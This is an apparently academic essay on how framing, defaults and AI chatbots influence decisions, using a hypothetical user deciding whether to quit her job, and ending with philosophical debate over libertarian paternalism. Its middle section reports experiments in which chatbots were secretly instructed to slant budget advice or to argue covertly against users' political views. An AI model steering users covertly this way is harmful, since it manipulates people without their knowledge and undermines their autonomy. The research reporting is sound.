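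Research on climate behaviour shows how much the corrected estimate can depend on the choice of model. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 studies of measures such as energy-saving advice. The uncorrected average was a benefit of 0.09. With RoBMA, it was zero, and the data were 63.5 times as likely under a zero average as under a non-zero one. But that analysis gave nearly all its weight to PET, a small-study model. When Hardaker and colleagues used only selection models, the average was 0.06 and the evidence favoured neither a zero nor a non-zero average. For recycling, the same 23 results gave an estimated benefit of 0.02 with the small-study models and 0.44 without them.

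The estimates alone can't show whether small recycling projects look better because the failures went unpublished or because small projects put more effort into each household. But there is some reason to expect modest effects whichever model is right, since even before correction, the climate studies with more than 500 observations per group averaged only 0.03.

A larger synthesis of fourteen meta-analyses of nudging, covering 1,638 studies and summarised in *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), shows the same split. Its average effect is 0.27 without correction, 0.29 after averaging across models of publication bias, and 0.004 after a correction for small-study effects. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) included incentives and training as well as nudges, and its average effect fell from 0.17 to 0.06 after correction.

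### Trials outside the journals

A better solution is to find a set of trials that includes the failures. In 2022, the economists DellaVigna and Linos obtained the full record of 126 randomised trials, covering 23 million people, from two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to selective publication and to the small samples in academic studies. Dung (2025) notes in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* that the government trials had about 10,000 participants on average and the academic trials had 484.

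Even the full record may overstate the effects of nudges, because a team that reports every trial can still choose which outcomes to emphasise and which background variables to adjust for. In *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) found that the results fit a model with selective reporting better than one without it, by about three to one. The best-fitting version assumed that the missing results were negative. This gives some support to the idea that backfiring nudges go unreported, although they call the evidence suggestive, not conclusive. They also checked 32 plans that one of the units had published in advance, and 28 of them didn't specify a sample size.

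The objection to the d of 0.43 also applies to the 8.7-point figure, as Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) argue in *Meaningless Means #2*. So we can't use the comparison to estimate how much any particular nudge's effect shrinks outside academic journals. But it suggests that someone who adopts a typical nudge because of academic studies will probably get a smaller effect than those studies reported.

Preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to a plan before seeing the data, also suggest smaller effects. In *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) report an average d of 0.23 for such studies of nudging, roughly half the figure from Mertens and colleagues. They are more worried about how much effects vary. If publication bias is severe, 95% of effects would lie between −0.92 and 1.08. They compare this to a sleeping pill that adds eight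 minutes a night on average but could add 108 minutes or take away 92, with no way to know which you will get.

An AI could easily nudge people without meaning to by telling them what others do, for example by telling Ruth that most people in her position stay. Research on health suggests that such remarks may have little effect. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (2025) covers 89 studies of messages about other people's behaviour. The average effect was small, and it disappeared after correction for publication bias with RoBMA, which gave moderate evidence of no effect.

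### Defaults

People who are pessimistic about nudging usually make an exception for defaults, as Szaszi and colleagues did in 2022. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons between opt-out and opt-in versions of the same choice, with a total of 73,675 participants. The average effect size was d = 0.68. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who chose it by about 27 percentage points.

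Correcting for publication bias did not reduce this average. The trim-and-fill method estimated that eight studies with large effects were missing, and adding them raised the average to 0.80. A separate test found no significant asymmetry. Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution about these checks because the results vary so much. Of the comparisons, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

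Maier and colleagues' later reanalysis (2022) groups defaults with other nudges that change the structure of a decision, such as portion sizes and menu layouts. Correcting for publication bias reduced the group's average effect from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 with only the most precise estimates, and the evidence for any average effect was inconclusive. Because the group is so broad, this result doesn't show that defaults are weak. It is reasonable to expect defaults to have a substantial average effect, though perhaps smaller than 0.68.

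Defaults can also backfire. In a study that Szaszi and colleagues describe in their 2025 review, a clinic sent some people an appointment for a colonoscopy and left others to book their own. Attendance was 22% lower among those who received an appointment.

Jachimowicz and colleagues looked at three ways a default can work. People may take it as a recommendation (endorsement), feel that they already have the default option (endowment), or find it easier to leave it in place (ease). Defaults had larger effects when they worked through endorsement or endowment. Endorsement matters for a reflection aid because someone who has asked an AI for help may well read its default as advice. If the AI agent with access to Ruth's email scheduled a resignation letter for Friday, she might take this as advice to resign.

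Most defaults inside a conversation are much weaker than this. When the AI moves on to savings, Ruth can change the subject back by typing a sentence. None of the 58 comparisons tested anything like that, so an average from pension plans and organ donation may greatly overstate the effect of defaults in a conversation.

### Rewording the same facts

The disease problem has held up better than most famous findings in psychology. The reversal in the original experiment had an effect size of about d = 1.05, and later estimates are lower but still substantial. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of framing experiments found an average of 0.31. Steiger and Kühberger repeated and extended that meta-analysis in 2018, corrected for publication bias, and found 0.52. The Many Labs project, in which dozens of laboratories ran the same experiments and pooled all the results regardless of outcome, found 0.60.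 A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found 0.61.

These last two figures are the most convincing, because nobody could leave out the sites where the effect failed to appear. But they come from one very specific problem. In *Accelerating psychological science with metastudies*, DeKay, Rubinchik and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on that problem's details by running many small experiments that varied what was at stake (human lives, money, animals or crops), the size of the outcomes, the probabilities, the order of the options and the layout. The effect persisted through nearly all of these changes and averaged about 26 percentage points.

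*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. When different people saw the positive and negative versions, the average d was 0.50. Small studies with weak effects were conspicuously rare, and many results were only just statistically significant. Trim and fill, a correction for publication bias, added 93 hypothetical missing results and reduced the average to 0.22.

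That correction may be too severe for most of the data. About 85% of the effects that McDonald and colleagues classified by scenario came from the disease problem or a modified version of it, and Many Labs, whose results were not subject to publication bias, found an effect of 0.60 for the disease problem. The corrected figure might be closer to the truth for other moral scenarios, but few experiments have used them. McDonald and colleagues also excluded decisions that affect only the person deciding, so their average doesn't directly cover a choice like Ruth's.

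Her choice resembles the disease problem in that she is comparing a fairly safe salary with a gamble. If the AI describes both options in terms of what she could lose, she may be more willing to take the risk. The table of two conversations suggests the opposite, that the language of loss leans towards the job, because it describes only one option as a loss. A designer who knew only that "losses make people take risks" could easily push her the wrong way.

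The evidence is weaker for other kinds of rewording. Describing a single feature positively or negatively, as with 60 businesses trading or 40 closed, is similar to describing mince as 80% lean or 20% fat. A 2021 meta-analysis of such wording for food found a d of 0.82 for people's attitudes but only 0.05 for their intentions. So hearing that 60 survived might make the shop sound better to Ruth without making her more likely to open it. Messages that stress either the benefits of acting or the drawbacks of not acting have very small effects, around 0.10 in earlier reviews and often indistinguishable from zero.

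These results support part of what Koralus says. Many equivalent rewordings probably make little difference on average. But when people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, framing effects are easy to find.

### Which thoughts come first

Query theory is more useful for understanding emphasis and order than experiments on rewording, which provide little evidence about either. According to the theory, people facing a choice ask themselves a series of questions, such as "why should I stay?" and "why should I leave?", and search their memory for answers. They tend to recall more reasons for the first question, partly because recalling one set of reasons makes the other harder to recall. A frame affects the decision by changing which question they ask first.

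If Ruth starts from the fact that she has a job, she might think of her pension, her colleagues and her mortgage before the waiting list for repairs, and by then she may have fewer reasons left to offer for the shop. If she started from the shop, she would think of the waiting list first and the pension might not occur to her, even though she would know the same facts.

Composto, Duncan and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, tested this explanation with results from 27 papers. They found that frames change the order of people's thoughts (d = 0.34), and that the order and content of those thoughts explain only part of the frame's effect on choice. When researchers changed the order themselves, so that people no longer thought about the options in the order the frame encouraged, the effect of the frame fell from 0.92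 to 0.39.

An effect of 0.92 is far above the average for rewording, so these experiments probably used unusually strong frames, and the reduction might be smaller for ordinary ones. The order of thoughts also can't explain the whole effect, since 0.39 remained. Still, this is better evidence about mechanism than a correlation would be, because the researchers manipulated the order and the choices changed.

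Every question a reflection aid asks influences the order of someone's thoughts. If Ruth arrives thinking about her pension, an AI that asks about the shop first could weaken that frame, but it would do so by giving her thoughts a different order. If the AI asked everyone the same first question, it would strengthen the frame for users who were already thinking about their shops.

### What the sizes imply

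The inevitability argument depends on the premise that a designer can't avoid influencing users, and this premise is weaker where effects are small. If two opening questions differ by a d of 0.04, about two users in a hundred decide differently, and for most practical purposes the designer can treat the questions as equivalent. The premise is much stronger for defaults and for choices between certainty and risk. The power of pension defaults therefore doesn't show that every sentence an AI writes must steer its users.

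Small effects also weaken the case for using influence well. Dung argues that a less effective nudge is less cost-effective, and that its smaller benefit is less likely to outweigh whatever is morally wrong with nudging. One could reply that a weaker nudge also does less wrong, because it interferes less with people's choices. Dung thinks that the wrong usually doesn't shrink in proportion to the benefit. If the objection is that a nudge is hidden, for example, it is just as hidden when it changes two decisions as when it changes twenty. His argument seems less persuasive if the objection is that nudges change people's choices, since a weaker nudge changes fewer of them.

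The spread of effects complicates both conclusions. A small average doesn't show that Ruth is free of influence, but a designer who can't predict which way a frame will push her can't use it for her benefit. The AI would then be part of her choice environment without being choice architecture, as defined earlier. Influence could be unavoidable even if the designer couldn't arrange it to do people good, as the cafeteria manager can.

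A company with enough users could learn to predict the effects of its own frames by testing them, as researchers have begun to do in experiments with chatbots. It could also profit from very small effects. Dung reports that the average academic nudging study could reliably detect only differences of at least 6.3 percentage points. A two-point difference would usually go undetected in such a study, but it would change about 20,000 decisions among a million users.

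## How much do AI framings change what people decide?

Most of the effect sizes above come from surveys, letters and enrolment forms. Some researchers have now had a chatbot present the frame and then asked people to choose. The shifts they found range from roughly zero to 37 percentage points, but the experiments are hard to compare because some chatbots only described the options, while others were instructed to persuade the user.

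### Scripted frames

*Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) used the most tightly controlled wording. Its chatbot followed a script with 1,100 people. It asked them a few questions about something unrelated, such as their taste in music, and then gave them a decision from a 1988 study of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever is already in place.

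In one task, people divided a safety budget between cars and roads. When the chatbot presented an even split as the current policy, 14% chose to give cars 60% of the money. When it presented the 60/40 split as the current policy, 51% did. In a task about teaching jobs, the share choosing the more prestigious college rose from 53% to 70% when the chatbot told people that they already worked there. In a task about investments, the status quo made no significant difference. The budget effect was almost exactly as large as in the 1988 study, and the job effect was less than half as large as it was then, so moving these tasks into a chat didn't remove the bias or reliably strengthen it.

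The scripts changed more than the wording, though. One version of the job task gave people two offers and no current post, while another told them "you are currently an assistant professor at College A". Someone who already works at College A probably has friends and a home nearby, so preferring to stay may be quite reasonable. Ruth already has a status quo, so her AI can only make it more or less prominent. Asking "Should you stay or leave?" draws more attention to the freight company than asking "If you had neither, and someone offered you both tomorrow, which would you take?"

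Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, also tested rewording on a separate group of 548 people. The tasks were a problem similar to the disease problem, a choice of restaurant with the distance in miles or minutes, and a choice between car and public transport with or without a line about the environment. Among participants who first had an easy chat, none of the three frames had a significant effect. Others first had a demanding chat, in which they compared invented musicians by fee, rating and number of shows and had to remember the details. Among them, the frame had a large effect on the disease-type problem (0.73, on a scale similar to Cohen's d) and a medium effect on the choice of transport (0.57), but no significant effect on the choice of restaurant.

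A reflection aid that takes Ruth through fourteen months of cash flow before asking what she wants may therefore be asking when its wording has the most influence. But each version of each task had only about 45 people, too few to show that frames are harmless after an easy chat. The status quo effects also barely changed with the difficulty of the chat.

### Frames that come with an argument

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that wrote its own replies, as real chatbots do. The researchers asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to act as a city mayor and divide funds between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Each participant proposed a budget, discussed it with GPT-3.5 and then submitted a final version. The researchers had instructed some copies of the model to take a liberal or conservative position,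 without telling the participants.

People moved towards the model's political slant even when they did not share it. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who talked to the liberal model gave education 5.0 points more and cut public safety by 6.6 points.

Fisher and colleagues then had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques and frames the models used in these conversations. All versions used much the same techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority, although the test for a difference fell only just short of significance. The frames clearly differed, with the conservative model talking more about security and the sacrifices of veterans and the liberal model more about fairness. This emphasis framing seems to have been the main difference between the models. But 48% of participants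 asked the model for its opinion on the budget, so many heard a recommendation as well as a frame, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

About 54% of those who talked to a slanted model noticed the slant, and their choices moved about as much as the choices of those who didn't. This is weak evidence that noticing a slant doesn't reduce its effect, since the groups were small and the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to notice. In another task, on obscure policies, even the supposedly neutral model moved people from both parties towards the liberal side on topics that liberals tend to favour.

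Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, set out to test the effect of framing alone. They asked 336 people how much the United States should spend on defence, on an eight-point scale, before and after a conversation with one of three chatbots. They designed all three to give the same accurate facts. One presented cuts as fiscally responsible, arguing that they would lower the deficit, another presented an increase as fiscally responsible, arguing that a strong defence protects the economy, and the third stayed neutral.

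Support for spending fell by 0.44 points among people who used the chatbot that favoured cuts and by 0.25 among those who used the neutral one. It rose by 0.18 among those who used the chatbot that favoured an increase. The gap between the two slanted chatbots is 0.63 points (d of about 0.56), which is close to the average effect of rewording the disease problem. However, the effect of the chatbot that favoured cuts did not differ significantly from that of the neutral one.

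Framing alone probably didn't produce this gap. The instructions to both slanted chatbots included the words "persuasively convince the user" but no fixed list of facts, so each chatbot could choose whichever facts suited its side and build arguments on them. The result is better evidence about persuasion that appeals to a person's values than about framing.

Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which a frame that clashed with people's values pushed them the other way. This is plausible, but their numbers don't establish it. Twelve of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favoured cuts ended up wanting more spending, but so did nine of the 35 who talked to the neutral chatbot. Wise and colleagues also describe eight of the twelve as choosing a lower figure while asking for more money for things like healthcare, so it isn't clear that all twelve moved against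 the chatbot. Of the liberals who talked to the chatbot that favoured an increase, 52% didn't change their answer, which they count as resistance. Only 11% moved the other way, compared with 13% of liberals who talked to the neutral chatbot.

The study covers one topic and one conversation per person. It began with 514 people but lost 178 of them to failed connections, too few messages or unfinished surveys. If people who disliked being pushed were more likely to leave, the chatbots would look more persuasive than they were. The conversations took place in 2024, and the paper names GPT-4 Turbo as the model in one place and GPT-4o in another. Both are now several generations old.

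### Eight weeks of hints

In all these experiments, someone had arranged for the user to discuss the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion without such an arrangement. They built a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 American voters used it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, the researchers told one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third group also used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation at the end with one that openly argued against their view.

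Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these shifts would have changed support by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Neither figure is a good estimate of how a frame would affect Ruth. The covert chatbot added remarks about basic income to conversations about other things. It did this in about 3.4% of conversations, usually in around 50 words, and 40% of the people in its group never saw a mention. A reflection aid frames every turn of a conversation that the user started about something they care about. So the small result doesn't show that framing in such a conversation is harmless.

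The large result came from argument. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. An equivalence frame adds no reason, since someone who knows that 60 of 100 businesses survive can work out that 40 close. The distinction is less clear for emphasis, because an AI that mentions Ruth's waiting list is also giving her a reason. But an AI can push much harder by arguing than by choosing what to emphasise. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was reliably more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, and the evidence suggests that it won by supplying more information, faster. Coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. A reflection aid that asks one question at a time gives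 up most of that advantage.

Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test that comes closer to emphasis framing. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either gave a positive view or went through the pros and cons. The positive version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.10. By the rough rule in the last section, a shift of 0.17 would move about eight people in a hundred on a yes-or-no question. That may be too high an estimate for Ruth's case, because the chatbot was still meant to persuade and opinions often shift more than decisions do. The effect is still several times larger than the covert campaign's, probably because everyone in this test was discussing the subject.

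People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that slants its product might therefore lose customers. But a question about pensions in a chat about resigning does not stand out the way a plug for basic income does in a chat about holiday plans.

### When the user's wording changes the advice

Users also frame questions for the AI. Ruth might type that 60% of shops like hers survive or that 40% close, depending on her mood or on which article she read. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording affects a model's advice. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, each with a decision to make and a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success. The prompt gave either the chance of success or the chance of not succeeding, and the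 model had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

Across seven models, the recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases.

| Model | Cases in which the recommendation changed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% |

Reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63%. When the answer changed, it usually went from "uncertain" to "no", or from "yes" to "uncertain", when the prompt gave the chance of failure. These two shifts made up about nine in ten changes, so when the loss wording changed the advice, it nearly always made it more discouraging. Random variation explains only a little of this. When Zhang and colleagues gave three of the models the same conversational prompt repeatedly, the answers disagreed 7% of the time, compared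 with 34% when the wording differed. None of the seven models is among the strongest available now, and the newest may do better.

If Ruth mentions the failure rate, she may be worried about failing, and a good friend would ask her about it. One could defend a model that simply becomes more discouraging by saying that her wording is evidence about her, and Zhang and colleagues accept that advice may reasonably vary when the AI doesn't know what a person wants. But such a model repeats her own framing to her as advice. If she arrived after a bad day at work, she might mistake the effect of her mood for an independent opinion.

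Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced the changes from 34% to 7%, about the level of chance variation. Telling the model to work out both probabilities itself reduced them only to 23%. A designer could therefore have the AI restate Ruth's figure both ways before giving advice. This would make the advice more consistent, but not necessarily better.

A model's final answer can also hide how much a frame affected it. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, gave the disease problem to Jev, a model that returns a choice together with a probability for each option. Jev chose the certain option every time under the gain wording and 97% of the time under the loss wording. But the probability Jev gave to the gamble was 34 percentage points higher under the loss wording. In an adapted version of the problem, switching from the gain wording to the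 loss wording lowered that probability by about 11 points.

Emphasis is harder to correct than probabilities. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two options in moral dilemmas, medical emergencies, Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. They then retold each case to bring out different values, stress short-term or long-term consequences, or make an option more vivid. Among three small open models, the retellings changed an average of 28.6% of decisions for Llama, 21.9% for Mistral and 32.3% for Qwen.

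Retelling a case through different values changed 36% to 47% of decisions, but part of this is ordinary instability, since a plain paraphrase changed 18% to 21%. Making a case more vivid had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Some retellings also seem to change the facts. In one of the paper's examples, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a sensible reader might treat those two posts differently.

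Telling the models to be objective made things worse, with more than half of all decisions now changing. So did asking them to reason before answering. Hwang and colleagues had more success by altering the model's internal representations. Their method, VALIGN, works as follows:

1. The researchers ask the model which values it uses to make decisions, and record the pattern of internal activity that goes with its answer.
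2. They identify the patterns that change most when a case becomes more urgent or more vivid.
3. When the model faces a new case, they tell it to step back and rely on its core values, add the first pattern to its internal activity and remove the others.

Decisions then changed in 13.2% of cases for Llama, 18.2% for Mistral and 21.1% for Qwen. The method makes a model steadier partly by tying it more closely to its own values. This may make a reflection aid worse overall, because Ruth's decision should depend on her values, and an AI less sensitive to her wording could favour one side more consistently.

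### How a chatbot differs from a printed form

A pension form can also put the same frame in front of millions of people, but a critic can see which box is already ticked and object. An AI that leans towards caution may never write the same sentence twice. It might ask Ruth about her pension, another user about his mortgage and a third whether her partner's job is secure. Each question would be sensible on its own, and a critic could detect the lean only by comparing many conversations.

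Human advisers have leanings too, but they don't all lean the same way. Suppose 1,000 careers advisers see 100 people each. Half the advisers cause four extra resignations per hundred clients, and the other half prevent four. Some people get bad advice, but the total number of resignations is the same as if no adviser had a leaning. If all 100,000 people instead consult one model that discourages resignation just as strongly, 4,000 fewer resign. Ruth can also get a second opinion from an adviser who leans the other way, but if she asked the same model again, she would probably get the same lean.

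Repetition may matter less than people fear. Velez and colleagues surveyed participants every week and found no clear sign that the covert effect grew. People who had more of the persuasive conversations didn't shift more, either. But the persuasion consisted of scattered remarks on a subject that few users had raised. None of these experiments tested a case like Ruth's. She might come back to the same decision for weeks, and an AI that remembers past conversations could carry its first summary into every later one.

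The evidence on personal tailoring is also mildly reassuring. Argyle et al. (2025) found that tailoring political messages to individuals, or delivering them through a conversation, was not much more persuasive than a single generic message. Yet chatbots tailor their advice even when nobody tells them to, because they respond to the user's wording. Two people with Ruth's figures, one hopeful and one anxious, could each get advice that matches their mood and believe it came from the figures.

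People may also push back less against an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, though a language model wrote all the replies. Those who believed it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. If the same is true of framing, Ruth would be less likely to object to a loaded first question from an AI than from a friend.

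## Does unavoidable influence justify deliberate steering?

Suppose the company behind Ruth's AI finds that users who hear the question about regret first are more likely to resign, and keeps asking it first because its managers think self-employment makes people happier. If Ruth complained, the company could answer that the AI had to ask something first and that any question would have influenced her. Thaler and Sunstein first made this argument to defend someone who runs a cafeteria.

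### The argument in steps

Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, describe the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what people take. She could arrange it to make her customers best off, at random, or to make them as obese as possible. The school version with Carolyn, in *Nudge*, adds profit, bribes from suppliers, and an attempt to give pupils what they would pick on their own. Put together, the argument goes like this:

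1. The director has to arrange the food in some order.
2. Whatever order she picks will affect what some people eat.
3. So she can't avoid influencing what people eat.
4. She can choose the order to benefit people, to make money, to do harm, at random, or to match what people would have chosen on their own.
5. Every option except benefiting people is either worse or impossible to carry out.
6. So she should choose the order that makes people better off.

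Thaler and Sunstein call their position libertarian paternalism. The director steers people for their own good, but nobody has to eat the fruit.

Sunstein has made this argument repeatedly. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (2015), he applies it to television channels (people are more likely to watch channel 3 than channel 150), to contract law, and even to constitutions, which influence people by expressing what a society values. He says rules that grew out of custom also nudge people, although nobody designed them. In his 2014 book *Why Nudge?*, he wrote that it "cannot be repeated often enough" that choice architecture is inevitable, a line the philosopher Kalle Grill quotes in *Expanding the Nudge* (2014).

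The food has to go somewhere, but the example also assumes that its order matters. Thaler and Sunstein (2012) say in *Choice Architecture* that they made the example up. The evidence on effect sizes suggests that the equivalent assumption is true for many defaults but false for many rewordings. Even where it is true, justifying deliberate steering takes further argument.

### Four different claims

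In their 2003 article, Thaler and Sunstein define a policy as paternalistic if someone selects it with the goal of influencing people's choices in a way that makes them better off. They later conclude that paternalism is often unavoidable, "in the form of effects on individual choices". But their definition requires a goal, and something can affect choices without anyone intending it to, as rain affects what people want for lunch.

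In *Libertarian paternalism, utilitarianism, and justice*, the philosopher Jamie Kelly follows this ambiguity through Thaler and Sunstein's later work. Their early articles say that paternalism is inevitable. *Nudge* says instead that nudges are, which Kelly accepts if a nudge is just a predictable influence. But a nudge in that sense needn't aim at anyone's good. In *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging—and Beyond*, Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015) avoid the problem by defining three terms separately. Choice architecture is the context of a decision, a nudge is an intervention meant to steer people, and libertarian paternalism is the view that governments should use nudges that benefit the people nudged.

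Under the slightly narrower definitions used for Ruth's case, there are four claims to keep apart:

| Claim | True of Ruth's AI? |
|---|---|
| Choice environments are inevitable. | Yes. She has to think about her job in some words, order and setting. |
| Choice architecture is inevitable. | No. The designer might not know how the questions affect people. |
| Nudges are inevitable. | No. The designer might know about an effect but choose the question because it is easy to understand. |
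| Paternalism is inevitable. | No. The designer might choose the question to sell business loans. |

The company needs much more than the claim about choice environments to defend what it did to Ruth, and Sunstein doesn't always claim more than that. In his 2012 Yale lectures, he discussed cases "where paternalism is optional", and *Choice Architecture* accepts that an organisation can sometimes avoid setting a default by making people choose.

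When he does claim more, he relies on the broad usage that Koralus compares to calling unplanned cities "urban planning". Koralus adds that we could call the uncharted Amazon "garden architecture", but that wouldn't settle whether a particular person may plant a particular garden.

### What else could the director do?

A defender could grant all this and still say that a decent director, once she has ruled out the bad options, will try to benefit her customers. Kelly replies that decent people can have other aims. He imagines a cafeteria in Ohio whose director can feature one dish at the front of the line. Chilean sea bass with greens is healthier for the customer, but egg salad from a nearby farm is better for the environment, which Kelly supposes matters more overall. If she features the egg salad, she influences her customers just as much, but for the sake of people in general. Kelly says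 she can use research on framing to predict how many people will take each dish, but not to decide which standard she should use to rank the layouts.

A director can also avoid paternalism by arranging the food for profit, since she then isn't trying to benefit her customers. Most restaurants do something like this, and it is generally accepted. A random order avoids paternalism too, though Thaler and Sunstein object that it might separate the hamburgers from their buns. In a 2012 article that Grill quotes, the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff calls nudges manipulative partly because governments intend them to affect people's choices. A director who chooses a layout because it is cheap has no such intention, however much the layout changes what people eat.

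Most opponents of paternalism want the cafeteria director to give people what they would choose on their own. Thaler and Sunstein reply that if the order of the food determines what people choose, those people have no independent preference for the director to follow.

Thaler and Sunstein's pension example shows how far this reply applies. In one study, 49% of new employees joined a savings plan when they had to sign up, and 86% did when enrolment was automatic. If nobody reacted against the default, 49 of every 100 employees would have joined under either rule and 14 would have stayed out under either. These 63 have consistent preferences that an employer could follow. The other 37 went along with whichever rule they met. Thaler and Sunstein partly allow for this, since they say planners can sometimes follow the majority when it would choose the same way whatever the starting point.

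For the 37, though, the reply also creates a problem for Thaler and Sunstein, who want nudges to make people better off by their own standards. Hausman (2022) points out in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that anyone who wants to correct people's choices needs a standard of correctness. Thaler and Sunstein use people's "purified" preferences, roughly those they would have with full information, unlimited thinking ability and perfect self-control. Hausman objects that this conflicts with the finding that people don't have a stable ranking of their options. If the director can't follow her customers' preferences because they have none, she can't use those preferences to decide what is good for them either.

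One solution is to use an objective standard, as the 2003 article recommends. This is plausible for food. The philosopher Judith Lichtenberg, in *For Your Own Good* (2016), points out that people can want cake and also want to be healthy in old age, and that it is reasonable to suppose most of them want to be healthy. The director can therefore use health as the standard. A similar standard is much harder to find for Ruth. We can't use a measure of health to decide whether a year of running her own shop is worth £20,000, and people who know all the facts would disagree about it.

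The school cafeteria is also a convenient example because its customers are children. Law & Liberty's *The Paternal State and the Police State* objects that a school can therefore rely on the authority it has in place of their parents. Thaler and Sunstein's company cafeteria avoids this problem but makes the conclusion less obvious.

### Imposing one's will

In 2010, Hausman and Brynn Welch wrote one of the best-known replies to *Nudge*. Collins (2018) reproduces much of it in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* Hausman and Welch distinguish freedom, meaning the alternatives a person can choose, from autonomy, meaning the control people have over their own evaluations and deliberation. An employer who sets up a voluntary pension plan gives her staff a new option. If she also designs the plan around the mistakes she expects them to make, she pushes them towards it. This leaves their freedom virtually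 unchanged, but their actions now reflect her tactics as well as their own view of the alternatives.

For this reason, Hausman and Welch argue that a nudge isn't always milder than a law. Suppose a government could get people to brush their teeth by flashing a subliminal message during television programmes. Someone who brushes because of the message hasn't chosen to in the way that a driver who wears a seat belt to avoid a fine has chosen to wear it, even though the driver's options were limited. Gingerich (2015) quotes them as saying that attempts to undermine someone's control over her deliberation are, on the face of it, as threatening to liberty as open coercion.

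Hausman and Welch do make large concessions. They even say that when shaping people's choices is unavoidable, it must be permissible. Framing and inertia would often have affected people without any nudge, and in those cases a nudged choice is arguably no less the person's own. Some measures, such as cooling-off periods, only counteract errors and don't favour any option. It also matters whether a nudge distorts people's thinking more than chance would have. The subliminal message does distort it more, but some of Carolyn's pupils would have responded to the position of the dishes anyway.

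But they think that even if chance would have influenced someone just as strongly, "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". Suppose two companies' AIs both open with "What would you be giving up?", and the question leads five in every hundred users to stay in jobs they would otherwise have resigned from. At one company, the question comes first because someone sorted a list alphabetically. At the other, an executive put it there because he thinks people should keep steady jobs. The same number of people stay in each case, but only the executive has substituted his judgement about their lives for their own.

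Hausman and Welch agree that an argument may succeed because of a soft smile or an air of authority. But they say that even if purely rational persuasion were impossible, offering someone facts and valid arguments would still have a hugely different aim from exploiting her inattention to get her to choose something she doesn't judge best. This seems right to me, and it applies to chatbots as well. An AI's friendly tone may affect Ruth whatever its designer intends. If the tone turned out to have no effect, a designer who wants her to reach her own view would have no reason to regret it, whereas the executive would look for a tone that worked.

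We can consistently say that unavoidable shaping is permissible and that calculated shaping imposes someone's will, because the calculation is avoidable. Some question has to come first, and it may affect Ruth, but nobody has to choose it for that effect.

Lichtenberg thinks "imposition" is a loaded word for an influence that people can escape. She adds that even if nudging does impose someone's will, so do law and government, and hardly anyone thinks these are always wrong. And some nudges seem entirely innocent. One experiment moved the signature box from the bottom to the top of a form on which vendors reported rebates they owed the US government. Companies using the new form reported an extra $1.59 million in three months. Lichtenberg says it's unclear whether the technique works in the long term, but she finds it implausible that moving the box to encourage honesty is even slightly problematic.

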